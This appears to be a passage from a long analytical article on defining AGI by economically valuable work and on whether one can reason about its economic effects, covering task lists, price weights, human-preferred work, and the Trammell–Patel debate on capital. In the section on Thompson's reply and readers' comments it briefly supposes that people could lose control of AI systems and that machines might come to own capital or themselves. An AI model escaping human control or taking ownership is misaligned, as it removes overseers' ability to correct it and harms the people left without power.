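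The choice of base year usually makes little difference to measured inflation from one year to the next, so a reader who ignores it is rarely misled by much. But with a change as large as the one in the example, the choice determines whether the machine did nearly all valuable work or almost none. A forecaster who says "most economically valuable work" without stating the weights has therefore left out most of the information.

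The example also shows that the first step of Togelius's argument doesn't always hold. Spending on A collapsed because people bought only twice as much of it. If they had bought a hundred times as much, A would still take 90 units, and the machine would still do most of the work by the new weights. For the machine's share to stay above half, people would have to buy about 56 times as much of A. Demand for food can't grow that much, but demand for software or medical advice might grow a great deal.

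Low spending on a task doesn't mean that the task is unimportant. If food production were automated and all the machines broke, people would quickly go back to spending most of their money on food. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly distinguishes prices, which describe how institutions assign claims on goods, from the question of whether something is worth producing.

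### Choosing a year and a set of prices

The simplest solution is to use the list of tasks from a stated year. Togelius considers a list for January 2025 and concedes that it "sounds like a viable definition of something". He objects that AGI would then mean something else a year later, and he expected such a famous concept to be less ephemeral. But the meaning changes only if people keep updating the list. A forecaster who keeps the January 2025 tasks has a definition that will mean the same in 2040, just as an economist can go on measuring incomes in 2015 dollars.

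According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, forecasting and risk research commonly uses a threshold of more than 90 percent of the economic roles of 2025. The threshold counts what machines could feasibly do, whether or not employers have adopted them. The paper's sources include *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

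Other forecasters don't specify which year's work a system must be able to do. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, use a working definition of AGI as systems that match or exceed humans at "most economically useful cognitive work". They think such systems could plausibly emerge between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. If a system in 2035 does most of the office work of 2025, but people have since moved on to other office work, the definition alone doesn't determine whether the forecast came true.

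The work involved in a listed role also changes over time. Togelius observes that graphic designers, travel agents, bank tellers and car mechanics had the same job titles 45 years ago but did different work. The list therefore has to describe tasks in enough detail that a tester in 2040 can reconstruct what a bank teller did in 2025.

A fixed list becomes less relevant every year. A machine that did everything on a list from 1900 would be excellent at harvesting by hand and looking after horses, but it could do little of the work people do today. Keeping the list fixed also avoids Togelius's claim that people will be better at new work, rather than answering it, because new work isn't counted.

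Even if the list of tasks is fixed, their prices can change. A and B were both on the list from the beginning, yet the machine's share of the work fell from 90 percent to 1.8 percent. A second remedy is therefore to value each task at what people paid for it before the change.

In *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the user ParrotRobot prefers the opposite rule, under which AI must be able to do more than half of valuable work even after the economy has adjusted. More than half of England's workers used to be in agriculture, but it would be odd to say that farm machinery outperforms people at most valuable work, because it doesn't produce half of today's value. Another user, robo, replied with a thought experiment in which someone in 1800 wants to know how important mechanised farming will become, and asks people in 2025 what share of their economy depends on it. The share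 is tiny, and so is the share for top hats, so the questioner concludes that neither will matter much.

ParrotRobot replied that under the old prices ordinary software might count as AGI. If programmers gradually automated half of today's tasks over 50 years, with technology much like today's, nobody would feel that AGI had arrived. This is a fair objection to using old prices alone, but a forecaster could answer it by requiring that one system, or a few, take over the work within a stated period.

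Valuing work at old prices shows how much of people's former work a machine can do, which is what the questioner in 1800 wanted to know. Someone choosing a career in 2025 has more use for new prices, which show what kinds of work people still pay for.

Valuing tasks at their old prices avoids Togelius's inference from "cheap" to "no longer valuable", because the machine keeps its credit for task A. But new tasks have no old price. Nobody in 1800 paid for software, for example, so a programmer's work can't be valued at 1800 prices. Someone also has to decide when "before the change" was, which is difficult if prices fall a little every year for two decades. Using old prices also doesn't settle whether people would be better at the new work.

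### Learning the new work

A third repair requires that the system be able to learn any new task as well and as cheaply as a person. Morris and colleagues quote a similar definition by Murray Shanahan, under which AGI is unspecialised AI that "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". Nobody has to list future tasks to state this requirement. Of the three repairs, only this one defeats Togelius's premise about new work, because a system that met the requirement would have no disadvantage in that work.

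Togelius's premise is plausible for machines that can't learn. He points out that new tasks become important because technology can do the old ones, so people are left with the work machines are bad at. A spellchecker, for example, leaves an editor free to judge whether a chapter is dull, which it will never learn to do itself.

But people who invent a kind of work usually teach it to others. The first software engineers trained newcomers who had played no part in inventing the job, and a machine that learned as well as those newcomers could have joined them. Togelius mentions that Jesus may have been a capable carpenter but couldn't have known that the world would one day need software engineers, or that people were able to do such work. This example weakens his conclusion, because a carpenter from that time, brought up today, could presumably learn to program. People had the ability to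 learn the job long before anyone could have put it on a list of jobs.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that any task people can measure can be automated, however complex it is and whatever qualifications it requires. A new kind of work has produced hardly any data, so on this view people would still do it first. But the paper adds that AI makes more of the world measurable, for example through computer vision and recorded interactions, which keeps expanding the range of tasks machines can take over.

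How much a head start matters depends on its length. Suppose 5 percent of all work each year is new, measured by the hours people would need to do it, and machines take two years to catch up. People would then be better at only about 10 percent of the work at any time, so machines would do most work better than people, but never all of it. For people to stay ahead at half the work, machines would have to take about ten years to learn each new task.

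The historical record supports Togelius. Unemployment, averaged over decades, has stayed roughly constant for as long as anyone has been able to estimate it, which he attributes to unlimited human wants. But the machines in that record couldn't learn new jobs. As *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) points out, earlier waves of automation replaced particular tasks and either left large areas of human work alone or created new ones that could absorb the workers. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo for the view that new tasks may offset automation but don't do so automatically. The historical pattern is weak evidence about machines that can learn. Even if people keep finding jobs, that won't prove they do them better than machines, because comparative advantage can keep people in work that machines do better.

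Togelius also objects that nobody could test such a definition. If AGI has to cover every task that ever becomes valuable, testers would have to wait decades to see whether the system kept up. Proof would take that long, but testers could collect evidence much sooner. They could give the system and a group of new recruits the same training for fifty jobs that neither has done before, including some that didn't exist when developers built the system, and compare the results and the costs. Morris and colleagues similarly want a "living benchmark", which according to *AGI Defined* would include a way of adding novel tasks. Success on the new jobs of 2026 wouldn't guarantee success on those of 2060, but employers accept the same uncertainty when they hire young people.

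This repair makes the definition much stricter. Clerk, the hypothetical system that narrowly met the charter's standard, would fail because its developers have to retrain it for each new kind of task. It could take over most of today's office work, with enormous consequences, and still not count. Apprentice, which learns any desk job in three months, would be a good candidate if its training were cheap enough. "Any" is also too strong, for the same reason "every task" is, and "nearly any" would be more sensible.

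### Unpaid care

"Economically valuable" could mean either "paid" or "worth paying for", and these give different lists of tasks. A parent who looks after her own child does much the same work as a nanny, but only the nanny gets wages. If two neighbours started paying each other to mind each other's children, a list of paid tasks would get longer even though nobody was doing anything new.

Morris and colleagues recommend that tests of AGI include tasks people value for social or artistic reasons, as well as economically valuable ones. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* goes further, arguing that care, friendship and parenting can stay deeply valuable when nobody pays for them, and even when machines can imitate some of what they produce.

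Including unpaid work could change whether a system qualifies. Clerk outperforms people at work that earns 54 percent of all wages. If housework and family care were worth another quarter of the wage total at market rates, Clerk's share would drop to 54 out of 125, or 43 percent, because it has no body and can't do tasks such as bathing a toddler. A forecaster who counts only paid tasks excludes this work by definition, so leaving it out isn't evidence about whether machines can do it. A reasonable solution is to value unpaid care at the price of the nearest paid substitute, as with the nanny. Friendship is harder to price this way, since someone paid by the hour for company is arguably not a friend.

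### Work that people want a person to do

Computers have been better than the best human chess players for decades, but people still follow the human championship. Whether a machine can do the champion's work depends on how the task is described. Machines are far better at finding strong moves, but no machine can be the best human player, however well it plays.

A handmade bowl is a more complicated case because its price depends on its origin as well as on the bowl itself. Suppose buyers pay $60 for a bowl they believe a potter made and $20 for an identical one they know a machine made. The extra $40 is for the human origin. The machine has matched the potter at making bowls, but its bowl can't sell for $60 unless the seller lies about how it was made. If buyers could tell the bowls apart and preferred the shape of the potter's, the machine would have failed to match the potter's skill.

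Comparisons in which buyers don't know whether a person or a machine did the work can separate failures of ability from a preference for people. They are particularly useful when either could explain the result. If patients recover faster with human therapists, the therapists may notice more, or patients may find it comforting to know that a person is listening. Some of a priest's work depends on ability, and some depends on who does it. A machine might write a better sermon, but a church that allows only ordained people to give the sacraments would exclude the machine however well it could perform the ceremony.

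*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known survey of AI researchers, questioned 2,778 researchers, many of them about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is "intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. The rest of a juror's work, including weighing the evidence, still counts.

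Without an exclusion of this kind, a definition that requires machines to do *every* valuable task would be contradictory if anyone paid to watch a human chess champion. A definition that says "most" would be coherent only while work that requires a human made up less than half of all valuable work.

This suggests a better version of Togelius's argument. Suppose that task B in the two-task economy is work that people want a person to do. After the machine has made A cheap, B takes 98.2 percent of spending. With a moving list and no exclusion, no machine could then satisfy the economic definition, however capable it was. It would be preposterous to expect machines to be better at the new work, because being a person would be part of the job. But this would be because of what buyers want, so it wouldn't be evidence of any limit on what machines can do.

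Excluding work that people value because a human does it can be abused in two ways. A sceptic could define any job so that no machine could do it, for example as "accounts prepared by a human being", and an enthusiast could dismiss every real failure by a machine as prejudice in favour of people. A blind comparison guards against both, at least where the customer can judge the result. The exclusion also limits what follows from AGI. If people spend most of their money on things they want from other people, most spending would still go to human work even if machines did everything else.

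In *Why AGI is impossible*, the mathematician Bachman proposes a different exclusion, limiting AGI to tasks for which professionals agree on what counts as good performance. Bachman had earlier defined AGI as the ability to do anything a person might do at a computer terminal, but now thinks no model will ever achieve this. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, which works well when the rewards are consistent, as they are for code, which either does what it should or doesn't, and for medical diagnoses, on which most doctors usually agree. But people disagree about what makes fine art good, and a model trained on their contradictory judgements learns to produce something average.

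He is right that "outperform" means little where people can't agree on who did better, but his explanation doesn't show that machines must be bad at art. Human artists also learn from teachers and critics who contradict one another, and a developer could train a model on one gallery owner's taste instead of averaging everybody's. His exclusion would also remove more and more of the economy, because he expects jobs to shift until most professional tasks require the highly individual judgement that his definition leaves out. If he is right, a system could eventually meet the definition without having to do most professional work.

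### Work that the law reserves for people

In many places only a licensed person may sign a prescription. A machine might choose the right drug more often than any doctor and still not be allowed to prescribe it. Morris and colleagues mention such legal, ethical and social barriers as a reason to define AGI by what a system could do, not by whether anyone has deployed it.

Legal restrictions that reserve work for humans can disappear overnight, unlike the rules of the human chess championship. If a parliament allowed software to sign prescriptions, the software would be no better than it was the day before. A definition based on capability would give the same answer before and after the law changed, while one based on how many doctors had lost work would not. The task list should therefore include prescribing but not the legal right to prescribe.

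Some legal restrictions do depend on ability, though. If a government bans automated sentencing because tests showed that the software made serious mistakes, the ban is indirect evidence of a failure. Other restrictions exist because somebody has to be liable when things go wrong. An engineer who signs off on a bridge provides a calculation and accepts liability for it. A machine could provide the calculation, and the law could make its owner liable, so accepting liability is a legal arrangement, not a skill.

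### Market value and mental ability

Even a perfect list of tasks wouldn't satisfy critics who think market value is the wrong thing to measure. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones reports the objection that economic value "is not a cognitive property". A system can displace a worker because it is cheap and works on a large scale, without matching the worker's cognitive abilities. For instance, supermarkets replaced many cashiers with self-service tills, which work largely because customers do the scanning. Conversely, a system could match human thinking in an area where nobody pays for it.

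Morris and colleagues share some of this worry. They doubt that economic value captures everything people mean by intelligence, and give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples of abilities with no well-defined price. They admit that the market may reward these abilities indirectly, because creativity produces books and films and emotional intelligence may help someone succeed as a chief executive.

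In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus calls the charter's wording an "economic redefinition" of AGI and an example of mission creep. He contrasts it with OpenAI's February 2023 description of AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The dates don't support this history very well, since the charter is from 2018, before that description. Work was also part of the idea from the beginning. Gubrud's 1997 definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, compares AI with the human brain but also requires it to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence.

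The defence, which Aguilera Briones also presents, is that AGI matters largely because of how it would affect work, so a definition based on work measures what society cares about. He accepts this for forecasts of the effect on jobs, but thinks that treating the result as a direct measurement of cognition requires further argument.

That seems right, but the economic definition still works. Economists could establish that a system outperforms people at most paid work without learning whether it understands anything or how it would behave outside a workplace. Togelius is also right that the economic definition is relative to a time and a culture, but it can still be applied, just as statisticians can count the people below a poverty line that is relative in the same way.

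The objection is more serious for definitions that use only economic results. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives $100 billion in profits and 10 percent growth in world output as examples. Profits are a particularly poor guide to ability. As *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* notes, a firm can earn revenue by exploiting market power or by leaving others to bear its costs. A monopoly with a mediocre system might therefore reach $100 billion when a company with a much better system but strong competitors does not.

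What counts as valuable can also depend on the choice of economic theory. *AGI and the Limits of Value Production* follows the Marxist tradition in assuming that only living labour creates new value, while machines merely transfer value and make production cheaper. Under that assumption, machines would create none of the economy's new value even if they did all of its work. The economic definition avoids this result if "valuable work" means work that somebody would pay for, whoever or whatever does it.

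## Whether we can reason about a system that does every valuable task better than people

People who agree on what AGI means can still disagree about whether anyone can say what it would do to the world. They are most likely to disagree when asked to suppose that some system does every economically valuable cognitive task better than any person. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) asks only what would happen if we had AGI, so he treats "We'll never have AGI" as a different subject. The effects of an event can be estimated even if it is unlikely, as when an insurer estimates how many houses a once-in-a-thousand-years flood would destroy. Cunningham deals separately with the objection that nobody can predict the future.

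The supposition here is that a system does every task on a fixed list of valuable tasks better than people, or equally well where some person already does the task perfectly. Several writers who discuss this idea also include physical work, which makes their suppositions stronger.

### The breakdown argument

Striking a match lights it only if the match is dry and there is oxygen around it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used this example in 1947 to show that a claim of the form "if X, then Y" relies on a background that the speaker rarely states. What we can call the *breakdown argument* holds that the supposition destroys the background we would need:

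1. To judge "if X, then Y", we have to hold much of the rest of the world fixed.
2. For claims about an economy, we have to hold fixed such things as scarce labour, wages, firms, property and people's reasons to work.
3. The supposition would sweep these things away.
4. Without them, no particular world is the one to examine.
5. A claim of the form "if X, then Y" is right or wrong only if there is a particular world to examine.
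6. Therefore, claims about what would happen under the supposition are neither right nor wrong.

People who find this persuasive may really have a weaker conclusion in mind, so it helps to separate three of them:

- *No conclusion*: nothing anyone claims about the world under the supposition is right or wrong.
- *No detailed conclusion*: some broad claims are right or wrong, but specific ones, such as what a nurse would earn, are not.
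- *No confident forecast*: the claims are right or wrong, but we don't know which.

The premises are meant to show that we can draw no conclusions about such a system. Writers who stress how strange the world would become usually don't go that far. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, called the creation of superhuman machines a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". But he still concluded that, in this new reality, developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably happen within the next century.

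*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the most detailed support for premise 3. It describes economics as reducing a very complicated reality to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and argues that the hard part is choosing what to keep. A choice that works for human economies could fail after AGI in several ways:

- Economists distinguish labour from capital because people can learn new tasks, but nobody can own them or quickly produce more of them. Tractors are the opposite in each respect. A company could copy an AI system as easily as any software, and the system might also learn like a farmer.
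- Property is often an entry in a database, which matters only while a state is able and willing to enforce it.
- According to Ronald Coase's theory, firms exist because managers can sometimes coordinate work more cheaply than markets can. AI could make both kinds of coordination much cheaper, so firms might grow, shrink or lose their clear boundaries.
- Models of competition assume that someone can count the competitors, but it is unclear how to count systems that can copy themselves and merge.
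- Adults have fairly stable preferences. Machines far more capable than people might change those preferences as easily as parents change a five-year-old's.

The essay concludes that most economic models of the world after AGI are "irrelevant or actively misleading", and that people who rely on them end up more confused than if they had just admitted that the subject is hard. It argues that economists can instead broaden their analysis to include politics, military technology and whatever else matters, or narrow it to one local question and mark the assumptions clearly. The essay objects to presenting the narrow kind of analysis as the broad kind.

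It also offers a calculation in which ten separate considerations could each reverse a result, and the usual view of each has a 60 percent chance of being right. An analysis that takes the usual view of all ten is right about everything only 0.6 percent of the time. This assumes that the considerations are independent, and it gives the chance that the whole analysis is right, which is lower than the chance that its conclusion is true. If each mistake simply reversed a yes-or-no conclusion, two mistakes would cancel out, and the conclusion would be true about half the time. The calculation is therefore a good argument against making a confident forecast, but it can't show that there is no conclusion to draw, because a claim that is neither right nor wrong doesn't have a 50 percent chance of being right.

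### AGI as a square circle

Some economists supposedly hold a more extreme view, that the supposition makes no sense, according to one of their critics, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) defines AGI as a bundle of chips, algorithms, electricity and perhaps remotely operated robots that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. In the discussion under the post, Byrnes wrote that for many economists real AGI is "like a square circle", so people who discuss it seem to be talking nonsense rather than merely being wrong.

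Byrnes says these economists are so used to the idea that certain things never happen in real economies that they reject AGI because it would make those things happen. He thinks they should instead reject that idea because AGI is possible. He is right that a long record of something not happening doesn't make it inconceivable. But the possibility of AGI doesn't refute a prediction that these things won't happen, since AGI may never exist.

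Readers disagreed about Byrnes's description. The reader he was answering wasn't convinced that economics training had this effect. This reader thought that most people outside AI who question the premise end up not taking it seriously, and that economists just expect less capable machines. Another reader pointed to a growing group of economists who study "transformative" AI. But a professor of economics agreed with Byrnes, and said that colleagues typically assume without saying so that AI will always be a tool people use. A second economist complained that the profession learns to see capital only as something that makes workers more productive. Byrnes acknowledged that he might be wrong about what these economists are thinking.

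Even the economists who sided with him did not identify a contradiction in supposing that a system does every valuable task better than people. Someone who assumes that AI will always be a tool has replaced that supposition with a weaker one, perhaps without noticing. Other economists have no trouble stating the original supposition. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work, and derives definite results for growth and wages.

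### What would follow from an impossible AGI

If AGI were like a square circle, claims about its effects would fail in a surprising way. David Lewis gave the best-known account of claims about what would happen if something were true in *Counterfactuals* (1973). His account uses *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could have been. "If kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over" is true, roughly, if kangaroos topple over in the worlds that are most like ours apart from the missing tails. Worlds in which tailless kangaroos use crutches don't count, because they differ from ours more than they need to.

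On Lewis's account, if X is impossible, then "if X, then Y" is trivially true whatever Y is, because there are no worlds in which X holds. For example, both "if there were a square circle, wages would double" and "if there were a square circle, wages would disappear" are true. If AGI is impossible, it is likewise true both that AGI would raise wages and that it would abolish them. So a critic who accepts Lewis's account can't use the impossibility of AGI to show that claims about its effects are neither right nor wrong, because all of them would be right, though equally useless for planning.

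Some philosophers reject this result. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, that is, constructed a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians later proved that this is impossible. Daniel Nolan pointed out in 1997 that if Hobbes had secretly done it, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. That seems true, and it seems false that they *would* have cared, but Lewis's account makes both claims true. Nolan therefore allows *impossible worlds* as well as possible ones, and judges each claim at the impossible worlds most like ours.

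On Nolan's view, we could sensibly discuss even an impossible AGI. Suppose a machine gave the right change more often than a cashier who never makes a mistake. Nothing could do that, but it still seems more reasonable to say that supermarkets would want the machine than that they would worship it. However, this view requires someone to decide which impossible worlds are most like ours, and we can no longer take logic for granted when reasoning about them. Timothy Williamson and others find these objections decisive and defend Lewis's result.

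Forecasters often mean something simpler than either account, a conditional probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 2 percent chance, and AGI followed by falling wages a 1.5 percent chance. The probability that wages fall if AGI arrives is then 1.5 divided by 2, or 75 percent. It would still be 75 percent if the chances were 0.002 and 0.0015 percent. There is no answer only if the chance of AGI is exactly zero, because the forecaster would have to divide by zero. That case does resemble *no conclusion*.

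An unlikely or unfamiliar supposition is therefore very different from an impossible one. We know that the tides would be much smaller if the Moon vanished tonight, even though nothing like that has ever happened and no known process could cause it. The existence argument gives some reason to think that a system better than people at every valuable task isn't a contradiction, since people already do all of today's valuable work, although it doesn't show that one machine could do it better. This is enough to answer anyone who defends premise 4 by claiming that there is no world to examine, unless they can produce an actual contradiction, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks there are too many worlds to examine.

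Lewis's account raises a further problem for the breakdown argument. When X is true, the world most like ours in which X holds is our own. If some system does every valuable cognitive task better than people in 2060, a claim made today about what would follow by 2070 will be right or wrong. People will be able to check what happened. Premise 4 can therefore be true only if no such system ever exists. Anyone who dismisses every claim about AGI as neither right nor wrong needs a separate argument that AGI will never exist.

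### Wilkes on thought experiments

The worry about too many worlds has a parallel in the philosophy of personal identity, where philosophers often ask whether either half would be the original person if people could split in two like amoebae. Kathleen Wilkes objected in *Real People* (1988) that such stories leave out the background. Readers don't learn how often people split, whether they can see it coming, or what happens to marriage and universities in a society where anyone might split overnight. She thought that our reactions to such a story tell us very little, and that philosophers should study real people instead, including patients with unusual conditions.

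The supposition similarly doesn't specify what the system costs, how many copies exist, who owns them, whether they obey their owners or how quickly they arrived. If there were only one copy and it took a year over each task, hardly anyone would lose a job. Wilkes's objection therefore works against anyone who draws conclusions about wages from the supposition alone. It is weaker against someone who fills in these details, because economists can say which conditions their conclusions need. Philosophers of personal identity, by contrast, ask how we would apply our concept of a person, and that concept may depend on more background conditions than anyone could list.

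### Trammell and Patel on capital, and Thompson's reply

A recent dispute shows what happens when people do try to fill in the background. In December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay about who would own everything in an automated future. They say explicitly that they make no claim about when AGI will arrive, and only want to know what follows if growth comes to depend on capital alone.

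They discuss "full automation", which requires that it be technically possible to automate every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital be abundant. Full automation goes beyond the supposition by including physical work. The requirement that capital be abundant also addresses how many machines there are. People might still work, perhaps for very high wages, but producing the things people value would not require their work.

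They argue that a person with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate more hammers, each one earns less and the workers who can use them earn more. This has kept inequality from growing without limit, so they think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he argued that capital tends to concentrate indefinitely. If machines can use the hammers, this correction stops, and capital owners' share of income rises towards 100 percent.

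Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Inequality could keep growing after that, because the rich tend to save more and have access to better investments. If one fortune grows by 10 percent a year and another by 8, the first will grow about six times as much as the second over a century. Trammell and Patel conclude that unless governments tax capital heavily and progressively worldwide, almost everything will eventually belong to the heirs of those who were richest at the transition.

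Ben Thompson replied in January 2026 in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He finds it odd to imagine that humans would still control machines with such fantastic abilities, and that property laws "as commonly understood in 2025" would still govern them. He thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of the machines. If the future were instead one of abundance, he would expect people's understanding of property to change considerably. He also wonders why it would matter who owned the robots if everyone could have whatever they wanted.

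Thompson also complains that Trammell and Patel are selective about human nature. They assume that people will still mind when others have more, even if all their material needs are met. He argues that anyone who assumes envy will persist must also assume that people will still want things made by other people, which would create work for humans even if machines could do every job. This is a fair demand for consistency, but it doesn't settle how much work that desire would create.

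One reader of the essay objected that it assumes AI will transform everything except capital, and that wealth will mean the same thing before and after the transition. Another thought it more likely that machines would end up owning the capital and the human share would fall to roughly zero. TheZvi, in *Dos Capital*, complained that the key assumptions in such debates are often unstated, and false or even absurd. OpenAI has warned investors that it may be hard to know what role money will play after AGI.

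Trammell and Patel partly anticipated this when they discussed whether democracy could survive once the economy no longer needed workers. They suggest that ordinary people might keep some power because they could still do a great deal of damage. The reader who expected machines to own the capital found this unconvincing, because a data centre in orbit is much harder to threaten than other people are.

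Thompson's objection would make the essay's scenario less likely, but it doesn't refute the conditional claim. Suppose private property has only a 10 percent chance of lasting for a century after full automation, and that Trammell and Patel have an 80 percent chance of being right if it does. The chance that property lasts and they are right would be only 8 percent, but their claim about what follows *if* property survives would still have an 80 percent chance of being right. In a reply to a reader, *Post-AGI Economics* put the chance that Trammell's central assumptions hold at about one in a hundred. This is a severe criticism, but the assumptions must have a determinate meaning for anyone to estimate their probability.

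So none of these critics supports the breakdown argument's conclusion. When Thompson says that losing control of the machines is more realistic than keeping today's property laws, he is claiming that one world is closer to ours than another. Albrecht (2026) writes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that he kept losing track of the essay's argument because so much changes at once. He therefore picked out two claims, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that, *given* this, only a global tax on capital could stop inequality from becoming extreme. Someone can accept either claim while rejecting the other.

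### Holding the past fixed

Premise 2 requires wages, firms and property to stay as they are while we ask what AGI would do to them. There is a well-known reason to doubt this. It seems obvious that if President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear war. Kit Fine objected in 1975 that Lewis's account seemed to imply there would have been no war, because a world in which the wiring failed and nothing happened would be much more like ours. Lewis answered that the relevant worlds match ours until about the time Nixon presses the button and then follow the laws of nature, and that how closely they resemble ours afterwards counts for little or nothing.

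The same approach works for AGI. On the day a system first did every valuable task better than people, there would still be salaries, companies and land registries, because they existed the day before. We hold that history fixed and ask what would happen next. We don't have to assume that wages or property would last, just as we don't have to assume that cities would survive a nuclear war. Thompson's objection then becomes a question about how long the property laws of 2025 would last and what would replace them.

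This answers premise 2 as stated, but a defender of the breakdown argument can offer a better version. Physics determines what the missiles do after Nixon presses the button, whereas predicting what happens after AGI arrives would require relying on regularities of economics and politics that we know only from societies in which human work was scarce. Those regularities matter more the longer the period we are predicting. In the first month, most people would presumably still have the same employers and landlords. We would have much less basis for this kind of reasoning about the 22nd century, the period in Trammell and Patel's title.

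Supposing that AGI exists also doesn't settle which history to hold fixed, since AGI could arrive in 2032 at a single company or in 2090 all over the world.

### Conclusions that hold in several worlds

Premise 5 is too strict in requiring one particular world to examine before a claim can be right or wrong, as an example from the philosopher W. V. Quine shows. If the composers Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither of these worlds is closer to ours than the other. Robert Stalnaker, who developed an account similar to Lewis's, held that "they would both have been French" is then neither true nor false. But on his account it is true that they would have been either both French or both Italian, because that holds in all the closest worlds.

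This gives the breakdown argument part of what it wants. Some claims about AGI may really be neither right nor wrong, because the supposition leaves open several worlds that are equally close to ours and the claim holds in only some of them. A claim that holds in all of them is simply true. Three possible backgrounds illustrate the difference:

| Claim | People own the machines privately | The state owns the machines and shares the income equally | The machines own themselves |
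|---|---|---|---|
| No human accountant is the best accountant | true | true | true |
| A tax on wages can't raise more than total wages | true | true | true |
| Income inequality between people keeps growing | true if the rich save more and nobody redistributes | false | unclear |

The claim about accountants is arguably trivial, since it only repeats part of the supposition. The claim about taxes is also obvious, but it has useful consequences. If wages fell to 2 percent of national income, a government that taxed them at 100 percent would raise only 2 percent of national income, whatever the property laws. Trammell and Patel reason similarly about land and other natural resources, which currently earn about 5 percent of the world's income. Taxing resources alone therefore couldn't do much to limit inequality unless that share rose.

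The prediction that labour's share of income will shrink is less secure than one reader of *Post-AGI Economics* thought. The reader doubted that its list of broken assumptions affects the models that predict this or explosive growth, and thought both predictions would survive even if machines became consumers or changed people's preferences. But if buyers wanted certain things only from other people, and spent most of their money on those things, labour's share could stay high. Trammell and Patel avoid this by requiring that every human product have a machine-made alternative that customers see as a reasonably good substitute. Cunningham similarly says that a preference for human service would affect who receives the income, but that we could infer little from it about how much of everything else the machines produce.

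Premise 5 is false, so the claim that we can draw *no conclusion* about such a system fails. But the claim that we can draw *no detailed conclusion* still holds when the conclusion depends on a part of the background that nobody has specified.

### Reaching the supposition one task at a time

Such a system may be easier to reason about if we approach it in steps. The economist Daniel Susskind uses the term "task encroachment" to describe how machines gradually, unpredictably but relentlessly take on more of the tasks that people used to do. In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, he defines AGI as the limit of this process, when machines can do every economically useful task more productively than people.

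Susskind adopted this approach after economists had failed to draw a fixed line around what machines can do. Under one influential theory from 2003, machines could do "routine" tasks, which people can explain how to do, but not tasks that depend on knowledge people can't put into words. Under another, machines would struggle with anything that needed social intelligence. According to Susskind, machines have crossed such lines, and newer economic models mostly let the boundary move. He notes that until recently many economists dismissed the limiting case as fanciful. In 2017 a group of eminent researchers wrote that "history books are usually a safer guide to the future" than science fiction.

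This is a reason to doubt premise 3, which assumes that the whole background disappears at once. If machines take over one more task, nearly everything else stays the same, and economists have often studied changes of that size. They can work out the effects, update the background, and then consider the next task. The economy may end up looking nothing like today's, but economists can hold most of it fixed at each step.

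The method goes wrong if someone forgets to adjust the background assumptions. If machines took over bookkeeping, for example, bookkeepers might be able to move to another occupation, and the same may be true of every other occupation considered separately. It doesn't follow that everyone could move if machines took over all the occupations, because each claim assumes that the other occupations are still available.

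Automating the last tasks may also have different effects from automating the earlier ones. Trammell and Patel argue that as long as people remain necessary for some important goods, greater productivity everywhere else could make their work more valuable, and labour's share of income might even rise. Once nobody needs human workers for anything, the income goes to the owners of the machines. An economist who saw labour's share rise steadily as machines took over the first nine tenths of all tasks could therefore be wrong to expect it to keep rising through the last tenth.

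Small errors also accumulate. If the reasoning at each of 20 steps is 95 percent reliable, and the errors are independent, the chance of making no mistake is only about 36 percent. A gradual process also may never reach its limit. If machines took over half of the remaining tasks every decade, some would always remain. The argument from small steps shows that we can build up to the supposition, or very close to it, and still understand what we are supposing, but not that machines will get there or that anyone's calculation of the consequences will be accurate.

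### What someone in 1700 could have foreseen

We can use history as a rough test of how much people can work out about a world very different from their own. According to Thompson, 81 percent of the American population worked in agriculture in 1810, and 1 percent did two centuries later. If we ignore trade and changes in diet, each farm worker fed about 1.2 people at the beginning of that period and about 100 at the end.

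Suppose someone in 1700 had asked what would happen if machines let one person grow food for a hundred. They could have worked out by simple arithmetic that 99 people in every hundred would no longer need to farm. They could probably also have guessed that food would become cheaper relative to other things and that many people would leave the villages, but they could not have foreseen what those people would do instead. Thompson's own example is podcasting, which didn't exist thirty years ago and now earns money for both him and Patel.

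Thompson takes this history as a reason for optimism, because people kept finding new work that nobody could have imagined and that paid far better than the old. A defender of the breakdown argument could cite the same jobs as evidence that we cannot reason about the future. Both are partly right, since the person in 1700 would have been right about farming but unable to say anything useful about offices. Being right about farming counts against the breakdown argument's conclusion, because it means someone could have known at least one true thing about an almost unrecognisable economy.

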